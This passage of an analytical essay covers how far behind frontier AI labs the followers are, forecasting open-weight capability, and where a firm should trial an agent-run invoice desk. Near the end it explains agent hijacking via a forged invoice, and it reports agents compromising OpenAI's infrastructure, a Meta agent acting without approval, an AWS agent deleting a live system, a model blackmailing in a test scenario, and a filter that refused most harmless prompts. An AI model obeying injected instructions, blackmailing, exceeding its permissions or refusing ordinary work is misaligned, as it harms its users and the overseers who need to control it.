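| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
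| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| xAI | 1.0 month (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
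| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Several labs had their longest and shortest lags in the same month or in neighbouring months, because a lab's lag grows by a month every month until the lab releases something, and then drops suddenly. DeepSeek went from nearly twelve months behind to less than two within a few weeks around New Year 2025.

Meta's jump was even larger. Two months after the low point in the table, it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.11. Claude Opus 4.6 had first reached that level 62 days earlier. However, Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. Mistral has not made a comparable recovery.

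A forecast for one named lab is therefore close to guesswork, so a firm that can switch models should plan around the forecast for the best available follower. That forecast is more reliable because one lab's release makes up for another's delay.

### What sets the lag

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) starts by comparing what labs spend on compute, the computing power they use to run experiments, train models and serve users. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Based on compute alone, one would expect the followers to be much further behind than they are.

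Lagging labs make up some of the difference in compute by using theirs more efficiently. According to the essay, an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps lagging labs more than leading ones. If both save the same share of their compute, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

The followers' own inventions mostly fail this test. DeepSeek has produced well-regarded ones, including a widely used training method and an attention mechanism (the part of a model that relates words to each other) that needs less compute. But large language models in their modern form, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. A lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but testing ideas takes compute, and most of the labs' compute goes on experiments rather than final training runs. Some inventions save more at larger scale, which favours the leaders.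 Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Copying does better, because methods spread through publications, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and just knowing that something is possible encourages others to work on it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute.

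Copying also takes time, which sets a rough minimum for the lag. Even a lab that knew a rival's training recipe on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving during that time. In practice, the copier must also work out which parts of the recipe matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying took no work. Leaders also copy followers, most easily those that publish their weights.

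That leaves *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Epoch considers it the most convincing explanation of how labs with little compute keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

DeepSeek's own experiments show how much distillation can transfer. It used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with these results:

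| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a model with a fifth of the active parameters scored less than five percentage points below the larger model. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. The smaller models' scores also fell far more on GPQA's science questions, so the MATH result is not a reliable guide to savings in general.

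Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (word fragments). Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens, and compute does not fall exactly in proportion to tokens.

Distillation takes surprisingly little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a distilled model tends to be strong on the benchmarks its makers targeted and weaker elsewhere, particularly at recalling facts. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own trial and error, and a follower has to build and pay for that itself. This may partly explain why followers do worse on long agent tasks than on short questions.

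Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it. A simple model turns that into months. Suppose the leaders' effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of their methods, grows by a constant factor each year, and the followers' grows equally fast. Then

lag in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly growth).

In an invented example, the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a follower with a tenth of it is one year behind. If distillation lets the follower do the same work with a quarter of the compute, its shortfall drops from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2.5, and its lag drops to about five months. The growth rate and the saving are assumptions, and the agreement with measured lags is weak evidence for the model. The model is still useful for seeing how much the lag might move if one of its inputs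 changed.

### What could make it longer

Leaders can make distillation harder by banning accounts that collect outputs in bulk, or by selling their strongest models only to selected customers. In the invented example, a follower that could no longer distill at all would go back from five months behind to a year behind.

Chip supply is a second pressure. US export controls already limited the chips that Chinese companies could import, so some rented chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Halving the follower's compute in the example would double its shortfall to a factor of 5 and lengthen the lag to more than eight months.

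Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Less frequent releases lengthen the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. A lab that is three months behind at each release and releases every six months ranges from three to nine months behind and averages six. If it releases once a year instead, the average rises to nine months.

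Using AI to speed up AI research could help the leaders most. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because other developers could have used it to speed up. If leaders generally become this careful, copying will also slow down.

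In September, JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI, with Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain found the public evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration weak. For instance, OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on Codex every month, but some of that could be work they had previously done in ChatGPT. METR's later assessment is stronger evidence because it draws on internal data, but it covers only one company, and a doubling of speed falls far short of self-sustaining acceleration.

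The open-weight lag could also grow if the followers stopped publishing weights, even if none of them slowed down. Firms that need to run the model themselves would then have to wait longer, while those that can rent a closed follower's model would be unaffected. Alibaba has recently kept more of its releases closed, though Baidu moved to open weights after DeepSeek's success with R1.

### Why followers may keep pace all the same

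Followers have kept up better than the compute figures alone would suggest. On the Artificial Analysis indices, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. These are the most successful releases, and the figures come from two versions of the index, but they show no sign that the leading Chinese labs were falling further behind before the new chip rule.

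Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less. The headline overstates the evidence, since UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber work. But the coding result does show a lagging lab reaching the frontier in one commercially important kind of task.

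Each of the pressures described above also has a weak point. Distillation is hard to block because it needs so little text. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens from Claude, a crackdown that stopped 95% of the traffic would leave 5 billion, more than it took to distill R1. Distilling broad agent skills may take much more text than distilling R1's reasoning did, so partial blocking could still hurt.

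The chip rule closes one route to compute but leaves others. Epoch AI mentions smuggling and, in the longer run, China's own chip production. In April, Epoch AI expected the gap to narrow only a little over the next two or three years and was much less sure about what would happen after that.

Followers also get some of the benefit of AI assistance in research, because their researchers can use released models, including their own open-weight ones. Models available to every lab do not widen the gap, so the leaders' advantage here comes from their unreleased models and from having the compute to run many more copies.

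Some followers are American. If every Chinese lab stopped releasing models tomorrow, a firm could still use Amazon Ergo, which was about three months behind the Chinese leader in early December. That limits how much the chip rule could hurt such a firm in the near term, though American open-weight developers learn from Chinese models and might slow down without them.

A model that trails the leaders by the same number of months can also be more useful than it used to be. Cloutier and colleagues argue that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement about how close it was to the leading models, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are good enough for much of that work. Once a follower's model is good enough for a job, a firm using it for that job has little reason to care whether the leaders are four months ahead or eight.

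The best starting assumption for 2027 is that the lag stays constant, though it is more likely to grow than to shrink. The chip rule is too recent to have affected any model in the figures above, and the lag has narrowed most clearly in coding and cyber work. A pause at the frontier labs would tend to shrink the lag.

### Forecasting one capability

Suppose a frontier model released in November 2026 is the first that can run the invoice desk's payments budget for a week without serious errors. The firm wants to know when an open-weight model will be able to do the same.

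The first step is to define the capability as a test with a pass mark, such as ten simulated weeks with no duplicate payments and no missed due dates. Without a pass mark, people will disagree about whether a follower has caught up. The second step is to find the frontier model's release date, the third is to choose a lag based on evidence from similar tasks, and the fourth is to add that lag to the release date.

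On general indices, open-weight flagships have mostly been two to six months behind at release, which gives a forecast of January to May 2027. On private benchmarks they have been eight to ten months behind, which gives July to September. Running a budget for a week is more like the private tests, because the task is new to the model and nobody can have tuned for it.

The early end of the first range is also less likely than it looks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, but a forecast should be based on the waiting time, which can be much longer, as it was for GPT-4. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Kimi K3 fell short of its level in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeded it on 4 November, so the wait was up to 148 days. A 148-day wait starting in November 2026 would end in April 2027.

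A firm with no better information might take June or July 2027 as its central estimate for when an open-weight model will pass the test, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that none does by the end of that year. These odds are a judgement rather than a calculation, and they allow for the chip rule, tighter control of distillation, and the fact that averages of past lags leave out waits that have not ended.

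The firm can revise the estimate by running its test on each important open-weight release. Rising scores on that test are a better sign than rising scores on a public index. A long wait without progress is a reason to push the estimated date back. If Yin and Wang's pattern also holds for followers, a firm that is still waiting in September should not assume that success is overdue.

Knowing the correct date would not be enough to know how far ahead the leaders will be by then, because the gap in capability is the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. At 15 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7.5 points. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be 15 points. In task length, if the doubling time of frontier horizons fell from 5.5 months to 2.75, the leaders' horizons would go from about 2.1 times as long as the follower's to about 4.5 times.

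A model's lag in months can be short even when the gap in scores is wide. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, reaching the level of GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, scored 60.

Conversely, if the gap in points stays fixed, the lag in months shrinks as frontier progress speeds up. A follower that stays exactly eight points behind has a lag of 6.4 months at the present speed and 3.2 months at twice that speed. This may explain part of the narrowing that AISI measured in cyber work, since frontier models were improving rapidly over the same period.

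Faster progress at the frontier would let the firm's rivals do more by the time an open-weight model can run the invoice desk's payments budget, but it would not by itself change that date if the lag in months stays the same. If the firm starts in July 2027 with a model that matches the frontier of November 2026, rivals who rent the newest model will be about 10 points ahead at the present speed of progress, or 20 at twice that speed.

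## Choosing which organisation runs the trial

A firm that insists on an open-weight model may have to wait until mid-2027 to try the budgeted invoice desk. A firm that rents the frontier model could start in November 2026, and the lab that trained the model could have started earlier. The choice of organisation also determines who can change the model if it behaves badly, who pays for mistakes, and whether outsiders learn the result.

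### Five candidates in order of access

Anthropic's Mythos-class models show how far apart the start dates can be.

| Who runs the trial | First use of that level of capability | What it can change | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier lab, in its own work | 24 February 2026 | The model, the surrounding software and the rules of work | Its research, security and reputation |
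| Its selected partners | 7 April (day 42) | The software and the rules | Early access and their own customers' trust |
| Its paying customers | 9 June (day 105) | The software and the rules | Money, data and customers |
| A following lab, in its own work | Some time before 4 November | All three, with its own model | Much the same as the frontier lab, usually with less money to cover it |
| A firm running an open-weight model | 4 November (day 253) | All three | Money, data and customers, with no provider watching for misuse |

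The last date is when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to pass Claude Fable 5 on a general index. Open-weight models could take longer to pass it on a firm's own work.

Selected partners get a head start, but few firms can become partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable is open to every customer and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply through verification programmes for security or biomedical work. A wholesaler would not qualify for Mythos, and would gain little from it, because Fable's safeguards have almost no effect on work such as invoicing.

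Paying customers can't retrain the model, and they may not always get the one they chose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and an invoice desk would probably trigger it less often. But a firm comparing two arrangements should record which model answered each request.

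Customers also have little reason to publish their results. A wholesaler that finds a cheaper way to pay its bills gains nothing by telling other wholesalers. The public often hears about such projects from the seller, as in Anthropic's series of customer stories, *Working at the frontier*. One describes how the Japanese company Rakuten has tested Claude models since September 2024 and now builds agents for teams across the company. Sellers choose stories about projects that went well, so these stories can't show how often similar projects fail.

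A lagging lab can change its own model, and it can rent a leading lab's model if that lab will sell it access. Several lagging labs publish their weights and training methods, but they don't have to publish how their finance departments work. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself can report its results without anyone's permission.

This order of access may change. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models in late November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If the pause lasts and other leading labs copy it, customers will be limited to today's best public models, and lagging labs will have a fixed standard to match.

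Some people at the leading labs would go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. The labs might then offer outsiders finished products for office work or science instead of the models. A customer could still set the rules of work, but it would lose most of its control over the software.

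### What the leaders have already tried

The main argument for starting at a frontier lab is that nobody else has its best models. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If a way of using agents works only with such a model, no other organisation can try it yet.

The leaders also use agents more heavily than almost anyone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. At $600 a day, a working week costs $3,000, well above an accounts clerk's weekly pay in most places. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so it can afford ways of using agents that a wholesaler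 can't.

This use has changed how people at OpenAI work together. Several teams held office hours where researchers brought broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions. But people still make the plans and often have to step in. Over six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

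A trial inside a frontier lab can also stop for unrelated reasons. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On 7 August it restricted its new Astra model because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week the computing devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Anyone comparing arrangements with Astra that week might have lost access to the model halfway through.

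Anthropic has also imposed limits on itself. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. That wait is short compared with a head start of several months.

The largest agent team that Anthropic has described worked on mathematics. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a proof of the theorem with every step checked by computer. Dozens of agents had produced it in 11 days, with a researcher directing them and a special platform tracking the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents repeated the task in 28.7 hours without a researcher's direction or the platform.

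One lead agent split up the work, 999 helpers did it, and all of them used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The helpers had no internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed actions afterwards. Anthropic had earlier tried running about 100 agents on one machine, but more than half of those runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

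The result only partly transfers to an office. The agents began with 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, and they could use software to check immediately whether a step was correct. An invoice agent has no comparable way to check whether a supplier's bill is misleading. Clear lines of authority probably also helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with defined requests and replies, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived equals.

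A customer could now repeat the experiment. The agents ran on an early version of Fable 5.2, which went on sale the day the report came out. They used about two billion output tokens, a third of the first project's six billion. At the list price of $40 per million, those would cost around $80,000, plus the cost of input tokens. So the leader's head start on this arrangement had largely ended by the time outsiders heard of it.

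Anthropic's shop trials are more like the invoice desk. In *Project Vend* (2025), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The safety company Andon Labs helped run the trial. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and added better tools, a second agent to make merchandise and a third to act as chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Mundane changes helped most. The shop agent had to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them, and it could always see what it had paid for its stock. The merchandise agent also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its job being clearly separate from the shop agent's.

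The chief executive agent was a failure. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it gave the gap between sales of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic notes that the chief executive agent and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Hadfield and Koh described this danger for agents that supervise copies of themselves.

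Project Vend is good evidence about what can go wrong, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing parts. It is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because the model, the tools and the organisation all changed during the same months, and customers had begun to tire of pestering the agent for discounts. Even this shop was set up more cautiously than the budgeted invoice desk, since the agent could not pay for anything itself and a person had to approve every purchase.

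The leading labs also use agents for routine office work. OpenAI (2025) described an internal tool that turns signed contracts into searchable data. Its staff had been reading contracts line by line and retyping the dates and billing terms into a spreadsheet, until there were too many to handle this way. Many accounts departments have the same problem, and solving it does not require an unreleased model.

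Outsiders can learn a good deal without running any of these trials. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, draw management lessons from Anthropic's report on Claude Research, a product that uses several agents to search for information. An expensive model plans the work and cheaper ones carry it out. The agents write their findings to shared files, so the lead agent does not have to read everything. Anthropic also found that teams of agents were poorly suited to work with many parts that depend on each other. This could be a problem for an invoice desk, where whether to pay one bill can depend on the cash left after the others.

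Frontier labs are odd places to test an arrangement meant for ordinary firms, though. OpenAI's staff have advantages that staff at those firms lack. The Next Web also points out that the paper by Johnston and colleagues does not address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use its product, and that no third party has verified the usage figures. An arrangement that succeeds at OpenAI might therefore still fail elsewhere, although one that fails at OpenAI would probably fail at a wholesaler too.

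### Why an incumbent might hold back

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect outsiders to be bolder than market leaders. A monopolist already profits from its existing product. If an invention replaces that product, the monopolist gains only the difference between the new profit and the old one, while a newcomer gains all of the new profit.

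Suppose a lab earns $100 million a year from chatbot subscriptions, and a new way of organising agents would earn $130 million but end the subscriptions. The lab would gain $30 million by introducing it and a newcomer would gain $130 million.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery objected in 1982 that the lab can't count on keeping its $100 million. If a newcomer is about to enter, the lab has to compare moving first with facing competition. Suppose competition would leave each company with $50 million. The lab then gains $80 million by moving first, because it earns $130 million instead of $50 million, while the newcomer gains only $50 million. On these numbers, the lab should be keener than the newcomer to move first.

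Jennifer Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) partly restored Arrow's conclusion. In her model, nobody knows when research will succeed, and the incumbent keeps earning its existing profit until someone succeeds. The more the incumbent spends on research, the sooner that profit is likely to end. It therefore spends less than a challenger does if the invention would give the winner most of the market.

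Arrow's and Reinganum's arguments both depend on the new arrangement reducing the incumbent's existing profit, and for frontier labs it mostly doesn't. A lab that sells by the token earns more when a customer replaces a chatbot with a team of agents. Agents already produce most of the output that OpenAI's business customers get from Codex and ChatGPT. Leading labs therefore have a strong incentive to look for arrangements that make more use of their models.

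Frontier labs have less reason to look for arrangements that use their models less, because they might lose revenue if a cheap model with good checks could do the work of an expensive one. They do recommend cheaper models, but only their own. Claude Research includes one, and Anthropic's release notes for Fable 5.2 suggested starting with the less expensive Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to work out how a wholesaler could run its accounts on a competitor's model such as Kimi. This leaves an opportunity for lagging labs and the firms that use their models.

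These arguments also assume that the inventor can keep the profit. But a lab can't patent the idea of one lead agent and 999 helpers, and a rival can copy it within weeks of reading about it. This weakens the incentive to invent for all labs, including followers.

Labs also don't always maximise profit. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but pausing general release of new frontier models costs money, which makes his claim more credible. He also argues that good practice spreads best from the leading company because its example influences other companies more. If he is right, a careful agent arrangement would spread faster from a leader than from a laggard.

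Arrow's argument is more useful for choosing among customers. A bookkeeping firm that bills by the hour loses income if agents process invoices in minutes. The wholesaler that pays the bookkeeper would simply save money, so it is more willing to try the budgeted desk.

### Why a follower might gamble

A competitor that is behind may prefer a risky choice even when it is no better on average. Luís Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) models an endless race in which each side chooses between steady progress and uncertain jumps. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses steady progress and the laggard chooses uncertain jumps.

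For example, a follower might be four points behind a leader that will gain two points this year. A safe project would also gain the follower two points, keeping it four behind. A risky project has a one-in-four chance of gaining eight points and otherwise gains nothing. Both projects gain two points on average, but only the risky one can put the follower in front. If customers strongly prefer whoever leads, and being six points behind is hardly worse than being four behind, the follower should choose the risky project. A comfortable leader has less reason to gamble, because it would lose more from a bad year than it would gain from a good one.

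Some evidence for this kind of pattern comes from outside AI. Josh Lerner's 1997 study of disk-drive makers found that companies behind the leader in storage density were more likely to improve on it. In other models of such races, however, a company far enough behind gives up.

The argument applies much less clearly to a lagging lab's own offices. In Cabral's account, a laggard takes risks because a success would change its place in the race. A better accounts department does almost nothing for a model's ranking, so a lab short of money and computing power would rather take its risks in training. The exception is a lab that sells agents to businesses and needs a convincing example, which its own finance team could provide.

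The leaders have not been especially cautious either. By the summer, OpenAI's research organisation was getting more work from agents than from people, before OpenAI knew how to keep those agents out of its infrastructure. One explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too evenly matched for any of them to play safe like Cabral's comfortable leader.

### OpenClaw

The agent program OpenClaw is a useful test of these theories because it let many people try a bolder arrangement at nearly the same time. Peter Steinberger, an independent Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 as Clawdbot. The open-source software connects a model of the user's choice to files, messages and other programs, and lets the model act with few restrictions.

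Steinberger went first, ahead of both the leading and the following labs. He had no model to protect and no existing agent business to lose, so he fits Arrow's newcomer rather well. He also didn't need a lagging model, because he and his users could rent frontier ones.

The leaders followed within months. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, in January 2026, and the attention it got sent more users to OpenClaw, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February. In March the chip maker Nvidia launched NemoClaw, a set of services meant to make OpenClaw more reliable and secure, and Anthropic let users start Cowork tasks from a phone. Perplexity and Snowflake announced rival agents for businesses around the same time.

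Lagging labs in China were just as quick. In February, Moonshot and MiniMax offered hosted versions so users didn't have to install the program themselves, and by March Tencent's engineers were helping the public set it up. Chinese authorities then warned state agencies and state-owned banks against running it on office computers. A lagging lab could spread the arrangement to many users very fast, but that is different from testing it, because rapid take-up shows that people want to try something and is little evidence of whether it works.

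OpenClaw had security problems from early on, including malicious add-ons that strangers uploaded to its public directory. Similar agents caused problems inside large companies. In March, an in-house agent at Meta posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee acted on the advice, and this gave staff access to sensitive company and customer information they should not have been able to see. Meta says there is no evidence anyone looked at it. At Amazon Web Services, a person gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

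At least one lagging lab has given agents fairly wide freedom inside its own company: Meta, whose best model was then more than a year and a half behind on Epoch's trend. Reporters made Meta's use of the agents public, and the company only confirmed it. Anthropic's shop and OpenAI's July shutdown are better documented because the labs chose to write about them. Before a trial starts, a planner who wants other firms to learn from it should get the lab to commit to publishing, whether that lab is leading or lagging.

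### Access does not settle use

A firm can have access to an excellent model for months and barely use it. OpenAI's business customers can all buy the same models, yet by June the gap in usage between the heaviest users and typical firms had widened to 8.3 times. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) suggests that firms also need to invest in training, shared workflows, data systems and governance.

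The gap between leading and typical firms was 11.7 times in information and technology and 5.3 times in manufacturing. Typical firms were similar across industries, and their use had grown only 1.9 to 2.8 times over the past year, so most of the difference between industries comes from the leading firms.

Those firms connect the models to more of their own work. Among weekly users at the top firms, 21% used plugins, which link an agent to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. At the top firms, 19% used skills, which are reusable instructions for a task, compared with 3% at typical firms. At OpenAI, 95% of active users used plugins every week.

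OpenAI sells the tokens it counts, so it benefits if customers see heavy use as a sign of success. It also re-ranks firms each month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same companies as in January. The figures show that buying access changes little by itself, but they can't tell us whether the top tenth are better run.

Codex use outside engineering is growing quickly from a small base. Between February and June, the number of weekly Codex users at business customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 5-fold in engineering. But only about 17% of users at organisations used Codex in the four weeks that Johnston and colleagues examined. Many firms that could run a trial now have not yet used an agent.

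For the invoice desk, the firm's readiness may therefore matter more than a few months of lag. A wholesaler with clean supplier records, a finance manager who wants the change and clear limits on spending will learn more from a slightly older model than a disorganised wholesaler will from the newest. A better model also would not rescue a project aimed at work where agents can't make much difference. Schneier and Sanders cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel 40% of agent projects within two years, largely for this reason.

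### When to pay, when to follow and when to wait

To choose an organisation, the firm should first run its own test, which uses old invoices or simulated weeks, on the best frontier model it can rent and the best open-weight model it could run. Both models should have the same tools and spending limits.

If the follower's model passes, the firm should usually use it, because it can keep the model fixed, hold its data in-house and probably pay less for each invoice. The main reason to rent from a frontier lab instead is that the firm has nobody to run and monitor the model. The firm should add the wages for that work to the follower's price before comparing it with the frontier lab's, and it needs to check the safeguards as well as the accuracy.

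If only the frontier model passes, the decision depends on how long the wait would be and what the desk would earn in the meantime. For a firm that means to switch to a follower's model later,

gain from starting now = months of waiting × (monthly saving − model cost − expected losses) − cost of switching.

Suppose the desk saves $6,000 a month, the frontier model costs $1,500, and duplicate payments and other mistakes cost $800. Starting now instead of waiting from November 2026 to July 2027 then earns the firm $3,700 a month, or $29,600 over the eight months. If switching models later costs $8,000, the firm still gains $21,600 and should pay for frontier access. It should wait if a suitable open-weight model is likely to arrive within about two months, because the earnings by then would not cover the cost of switching.

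The result is most sensitive to the losses. If the agents' mistakes cost $4,000 a month instead of $800, the firm earns only $4,000 from running the desk for eight months and ends up $4,000 worse off than if it had waited. A firm that can't estimate its losses should start with the version in which a clerk approves every payment. That version puts little money at risk and gives the firm the error rates it needs for the formula.

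The formula leaves out what the firm learns. By starting early, the firm might learn how to divide the work or where suppliers cause trouble, and much of that knowledge will still be useful with a different model. This favours paying for access when the formula gives a close result, but less so if a frontier lab has already published the same lessons.

A trial inside a lab makes sense in fewer cases. If the arrangement needs an unreleased model, only the frontier lab or its partners can run the trial. If it needs changes to how the model is trained, a following lab is a reasonable choice, provided the lab will publish the results and its staff resemble the people who will use the arrangement. The invoice desk needs neither an unreleased model nor changes to training, so a wholesaler using a following lab's model is a better place for the trial than that lab's finance department.

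If no available model passes the test, the firm should wait. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that the coding company Cognition was founded on the bet that agents should run in the cloud for hours at a time, and that for its first year the models weren't good enough. Long-running agents were Cognition's whole business, so it had reason to start before the models were ready. A wholesaler has no such reason. While it waits, it can clean up its supplier records, decide who may approve what, and collect examples of the mistakes its clerks already make. It can repeat the test when an important new model comes out.

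## Checking a following lab's safeguards

Testing a follower's model on old invoices shows whether it can do the wholesaler's work, but not how it will respond to a forged invoice containing instructions to change a supplier's bank details. In *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its owner's. Anyone can send an accounts desk an invoice, so the desk needs protection against hijacking from the first day.

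### Three layers of protection

Safeguards come in three layers. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions inside a document. The provider can filter the model's inputs and outputs and have staff look for signs of abuse. The firm that uses the model can add spending limits, approval steps, restricted access and logs. How much of each layer a firm has depends on who runs the model.

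| Layer | Developer's own service | Weights on a hosting company's machines | Weights on the firm's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Present, but the developer can change it | Present, if the host has not altered the weights | Present, unless someone has retrained the copy |
| Provider's filters and monitoring | The developer's | Only what the host adds, possibly nothing | None, unless the firm builds them |
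| The firm's controls | The firm's job | The firm's job | The firm's job, along with everything in the row above |

The published weights of an open-weight model don't include the developer's filter, which is separate software. A firm that rents the model from a hosting company may wrongly assume that the filter comes with it.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter and the model's step-by-step reasoning on, and then ran the official weights on another host with neither. In 100 runs of a fictional scenario where the model could resort to blackmail, it did so 4% of the time on Moonshot's service. The rate on the other host was 22% or 26%, depending on the grading method. Because the filter and the reasoning changed together, the audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter.

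With Moonshot's filter, the service also gave no useful answer to 70% of the harmless prompts in a standard test of excessive caution, compared with 4% for the unfiltered weights. It stopped 98% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86.5% for the unfiltered weights. One small firm did the audit, using single exchanges without tools, so it is weak evidence about an agent that works for hours.

A missing filter would hurt the wholesaler less than these figures suggest, because providers' filters are mostly meant to stop customers who want help with weapons or hacking. A lack of monitoring would hurt it more, because without it nobody outside the firm would notice if the wholesaler's agent began to behave oddly.

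### How the companies score

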